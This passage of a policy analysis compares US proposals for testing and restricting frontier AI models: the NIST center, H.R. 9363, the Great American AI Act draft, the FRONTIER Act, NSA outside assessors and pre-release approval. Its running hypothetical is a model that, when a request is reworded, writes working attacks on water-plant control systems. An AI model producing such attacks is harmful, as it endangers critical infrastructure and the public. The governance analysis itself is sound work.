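The center therefore lost some of the protection its separation was supposed to provide, and it had little influence on the original decision. Nobody had to consult it before shutting down Fable or explain any disagreement with it. Its one clear success came afterwards, when it and the NSA reportedly rejected Anthropic's first fixes. Anthropic had to take that judgment seriously because Commerce was still keeping the company's models off the market.

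This is some evidence that a tester without regulatory powers can influence decisions when an agency with those powers waits for its findings. Commerce made its decision depend on the center's tests when it restored the models, but apparently not when it removed them.

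## Staying in NIST, moving out, or adding legal force

Where the center's testers work and what the law requires of developers are separate choices, and each has already changed without the other. From January 2024, Executive Order 14110 made developers report to BIS while the testers stayed in NIST. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave classified cyber testing to the NSA without requiring anything of developers. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would change both by making testing compulsory and putting it in the Energy Department.

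Two other proposals come from Obernolte, the sponsor of H.R. 9363, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June 2026 they published a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In July they turned its audit provisions into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and added a power to stop dangerous models.

To compare the proposals, suppose a developer is ten days from launching a model when a tester discovers that rewording a request is enough to get the model to write working attacks on the control systems of water plants. If the center found this today, it would tell the developer, but nobody would have to decide anything before launch day. The developer could fix the flaw, postpone the launch or do neither. The Commerce Department could send an export-control letter, which would raise the same legal doubts as the one it sent to Anthropic.

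| Proposal | Who decides on a release | Who tests | What a developer must do | Cost | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of moving the center (H.R. 9363) | The developer | The center | Nothing new | No separate money for the study | The center's low rank |
| Great American AI Act draft | The developer | Private auditors, and the center by agreement | Publish a safety plan, hire a licensed auditor, report incidents | $100 million a year, plus auditors' charges to developers | Reliance on consent, lack of money |
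| FRONTIER Act | The developer, unless the commerce secretary issues an emergency order | Private auditors | Much the same, and obey emergency orders | Registration fees and auditors' charges | No procedure for stopping a model |
| Outside assessors for the NSA | The developer | The NSA, with research centers checking its methods | Nothing new | No estimate | Nobody checks the NSA |
| Approval before release | The approving agency | That agency or testers it trusts | Wait for permission | A full review of every covered model | A developer can ignore a bad result |

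### The study in H.R. 9363

H.R. 9363 would keep the center in NIST, but the House Science Committee's text also lets the commerce secretary study whether to transfer it to an agency of the Commerce Department or make it an agency of its own. The study could also recommend new powers and more money. The secretary "may" conduct the study and has no deadline for doing so, although Transformer describes the bill as calling for it. If the secretary does carry out the study, he or she would have 30 days to send it to the two congressional committees that oversee NIST.

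The center could move to BIS, since both are part of Commerce, or become its own agency. In the imagined case, a move to BIS would put the testers under the same under secretary as the officials who write export-control letters, and a letter could go out the same afternoon. As its own agency, the center would have no more power over the launch than it has now, but its director could take the finding straight to the secretary instead of going through NIST.

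Developers would probably be less candid with testers inside BIS, which can punish them. Supporters of the move can reply that companies have feared punishment since June 2026 anyway, but that seems a poor reason to make the threat permanent. The candor objection is much weaker against a separate agency, but an office with only $20 million a year would then have to pay for its own lawyers, personnel staff and computer security, some of which it can now share with the rest of NIST. It would also lose NIST's name, which is partly why companies trust it.

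### Where the Great American AI Act would put the center

News reports disagree about where the draft would put the center. Transformer reads the draft as moving the center out of NIST but keeping it in the Commerce Department, while Cybersecurity Dive describes the draft as writing NIST's existing center into law.

The draft doesn't require the center to stay in NIST or to move out. Section 102 requires the commerce secretary to establish a center but doesn't specify where in the department, whereas H.R. 9363 includes the words "in the National Institute of Standards and Technology". The center would "collaborate" with NIST's laboratories, which suggests a separate body, but its director would have to post some of the new regulations on NIST's website, which suggests that it would be part of NIST. The secretary could apparently leave the center where it is or put it anywhere else in the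 department.

The draft is much clearer about the center's powers. The center would license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. It would write the rules for them, receive their reports, order extra audits and refer violations to the Attorney General. This would make it a regulator of auditors and, through them, partly of developers. It would still need developers' consent to test unreleased models itself.

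The main duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using over 10²⁶ operations. Each would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Each would also have to hire a licensed auditor to audit it every six months, and give the auditor access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

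The auditor would judge whether the developer had reduced the danger to an acceptable level, which the draft defines as the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is very permissive. If a developer expects its model to bring $100 billion in benefits and sees a 5 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is 0.05 × $1 trillion = $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Nobody knows how to measure the benefits or the risk well, and the developer will usually have a more detailed estimate of the benefits than the auditor.

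### Ten days with a licensed auditor

Suppose the auditor in the imagined case finds the flaw and concludes that its last favorable report no longer holds. The auditor has seven days to tell the center. The developer then has seven more days to respond, and must attach the auditor's signed opinion on whether the planned fixes are adequate. If both use all their time, the response arrives on day 14, four days after the launch.

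The developer could also launch against the auditor's advice because, as Transformer points out, the draft doesn't require companies to follow their auditors' recommendations. An auditor must go to the Attorney General if a developer's failure to comply with the audit rules creates an imminent catastrophic risk. But a developer complies with those rules by hiring an auditor, opening its files and sending in its reports on time, no matter how dangerous its model is.

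The draft would still make a reckless launch riskier for the company. By launch day, the company would have to publish the results of its own risk assessments, and it could not knowingly give a false impression of the danger. It could redact details to protect public safety, so the public might learn only that a problem existed, but the center could see the auditor's full report.

Critics of private auditing worry that auditors will go easy on the companies that pay them. Only a few developers would need an auditor, so losing one client could ruin an auditing firm. The draft also protects auditors from lawsuits over a disaster unless they caused death or serious injury through willful misconduct, which removes a reason to be careful. But an applicant for a license would have to prove its independence from the AI industry, and the center would have to revoke the license of an auditor whose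 approved models turned out to be unsafe. The center could also order a second audit to check the first. These protections are reasonable if there are plenty of auditors, but the center will hesitate to revoke a license if there are only two or three.

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promoted the idea of licensed auditors, says it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. That addresses suspicion about Fathom's motives, but not the problem of who pays the auditors.

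On the other side, Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its requirements to share data. The complaint is understandable, because the center would be asking companies for voluntary help while running a compulsory system. The draft tries to keep companies candid with the same bar on regulatory use as H.R. 9363, but this may weaken the audits. No government could use information a company provided under the center's list of duties to regulate that company. Those duties include running the audit system, so a developer could argue that the bar covers its audit responses too. The drafters presumably didn't intend this, because the duties also include referring cases for enforcement.

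### The price of preemption

In exchange for these duties, the draft would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use models. Preemption would begin when the bill became law and last three years, but developers would have a year to publish safety plans and hire auditors. For most of that year, states could not enforce their own rules on development, and the main federal rules would not yet apply. The federal duties would also end after three years, so a developer might face only two years of audits.

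Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Nextgov/FCW (*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*) that the draft turns the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A developer can fairly reply that following several states' rules for one model is wasteful. That is a good argument for a single federal standard, but it gives little reason to remove the state rules a year before that standard takes effect.

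### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is drawn from the larger draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It would add legal force without moving the center. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) mentions no role for the center.

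The bill has three tiers of developers. All developers of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report when they launch one and tell the government about serious incidents. Those that had also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would register and be audited yearly on whether they follow their own safety plans. Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed auditor to judge whether the plans are good enough. A company that had spent $9 billion could therefore build one of the world's best models without such an auditor. The bill lets the under secretary raise these thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

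In the imagined case, the auditor would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours that the flaw posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then stop the launch with a provisional order lasting 45 days, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a written finding and last another 90 days, so the two orders could hold the model back for 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and violating one could cost up to $10 million a day.

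This would be a much better procedure than the one Anthropic faced in June. A company that received an order could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify it, and could then go to court. The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could perhaps get around this by citing export law and giving a different reason.

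The secretary, a politician, would still make the final decision. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice, and might stop one company's model while sparing a competitor's. The hearing, the court review and the reports to Congress on every order would partly protect against such abuse. However, they would expose it more quickly than they could undo it, because a developer can lose its lead during a delay of a few weeks.

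The center could contribute through its test methods. If the secretary has published test methods that are relevant to a final order, the department must apply them and attach the results. NIST's methods might count as published by the secretary, and a court could then compare the secretary's conclusion with the evidence.

The bill's 72-hour duty applies to licensed auditors but not to the center, which leaves a gap if the center's own testers find the flaw. If Congress also passed H.R. 9363, its bar on regulatory use might prevent the secretary from basing an order on information a developer had volunteered to the center. Congress could fix this with an exception for emergencies, but developers would then have to accept that a voluntary test might stop a launch.

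### Checking the NSA's benchmarks

For the classified tests under Executive Order 14409, Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have the Defense Department choose federally funded research centers to check the NSA's standards for evaluating models. These centers are private or university-run organizations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Liu names four: MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

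Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu takes this division of labor from FedRAMP, a program in which outside assessors examine cloud services before agencies approve them for government use.

NIST would separately publish criteria, with advice from the heads of the NSA and CISA, for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. No public criteria exist now, so a water utility can't tell whether it qualifies or what it would have to change. Writing such criteria is ordinary work for NIST and needs no power over developers.

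Outside assessors would help in the imagined case only if the NSA's tests had missed the flaw. Suppose the NSA had scored the model below its secret threshold. An assessor who had already examined the test might have warned that it left out industrial control systems, and the NSA could have added them. If the assessor started work only on the day the flaw was found, the review would probably finish after the launch. The developer could launch the model in either case, since the proposal doesn't make the framework compulsory.

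In response to the worry about delay, Liu says these research centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That should save months of preparation, though each check would still take time. Capture is a harder problem. The research centers don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess, which is an advantage over private auditors. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and a center that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract. Assessors could send their disagreements to Congress's intelligence committees, which would make them harder to suppress.

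### Approval before release

The senators' licensing frameworks of 2023 and 2024 went furthest toward mandatory approval. Under a full approval system, a developer could launch a model only after an agency had tested it, or reviewed other people's tests, and given permission. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires less than this because a developer that takes part in testing can release its model whatever the result. The FRONTIER Act also allows a launch unless the secretary steps in.

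Requiring approval is the simplest way to handle the imagined case. The agency refuses permission, the developer fixes the flaw, and the testers repeat their tests. Nobody has to prove an emergency within ten days, and the developer, not the government, has a reason to hurry.

The number of reviews might be manageable. If five developers each released four major models a year, and each review took 30 days, the agency would handle 20 reviews a year, with between one and two under way at a time on average. Staff and computing for thorough tests would still cost far more than the center has now. Reviews would also delay every model, including harmless ones, by up to a month unless developers submitted them earlier.

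An agency required to certify a model as safe might never be able to do so honestly, because a clean test result proves little. A better law would require only that the model pass a defined set of tests, and would let the developer go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. That would limit delay, but the agency would sometimes approve a dangerous model because nobody had thought of the right test.

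An approval requirement would also need a new statute. Developers of open-weight models might argue that publishing a model is speech, which American courts rarely let the government block in advance. The government would have a stronger case if the law covered only a few listed dangers and gave companies a quick appeal. Developers would also have a strong incentive to make their models look as harmless as possible to the agency. Penalties for hiding known problems would help, as would keeping some voluntary research separate from the approval decision.

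### After the November elections

None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Transformer judged that the preemption clause had left the Great American AI Act draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress, so its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately.

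The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one of the Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). No committee seems to have voted on the bill since.

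Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, when all unpassed bills lapse. Democratic control probably makes compulsory audits more likely and preemption less likely. In June the House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the Great American AI Act draft, telling Nextgov/FCW that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Ted Lieu, one of the commission's chairs, has his own bill to write the center into law. But Democrats can't simply drop preemption and keep the rest, because they may need Republican votes and will almost certainly need President Trump's signature.

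Mandatory approval is further from becoming law. The senators discussing a power to block releases had published no bill text by mid-September, and the Republicans among them will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but warned that regulation might take a while.

Liu's proposal seems to need no new law. The Defense Department and NIST could start on it under the existing executive order, but neither appears to have announced any plan to do so.
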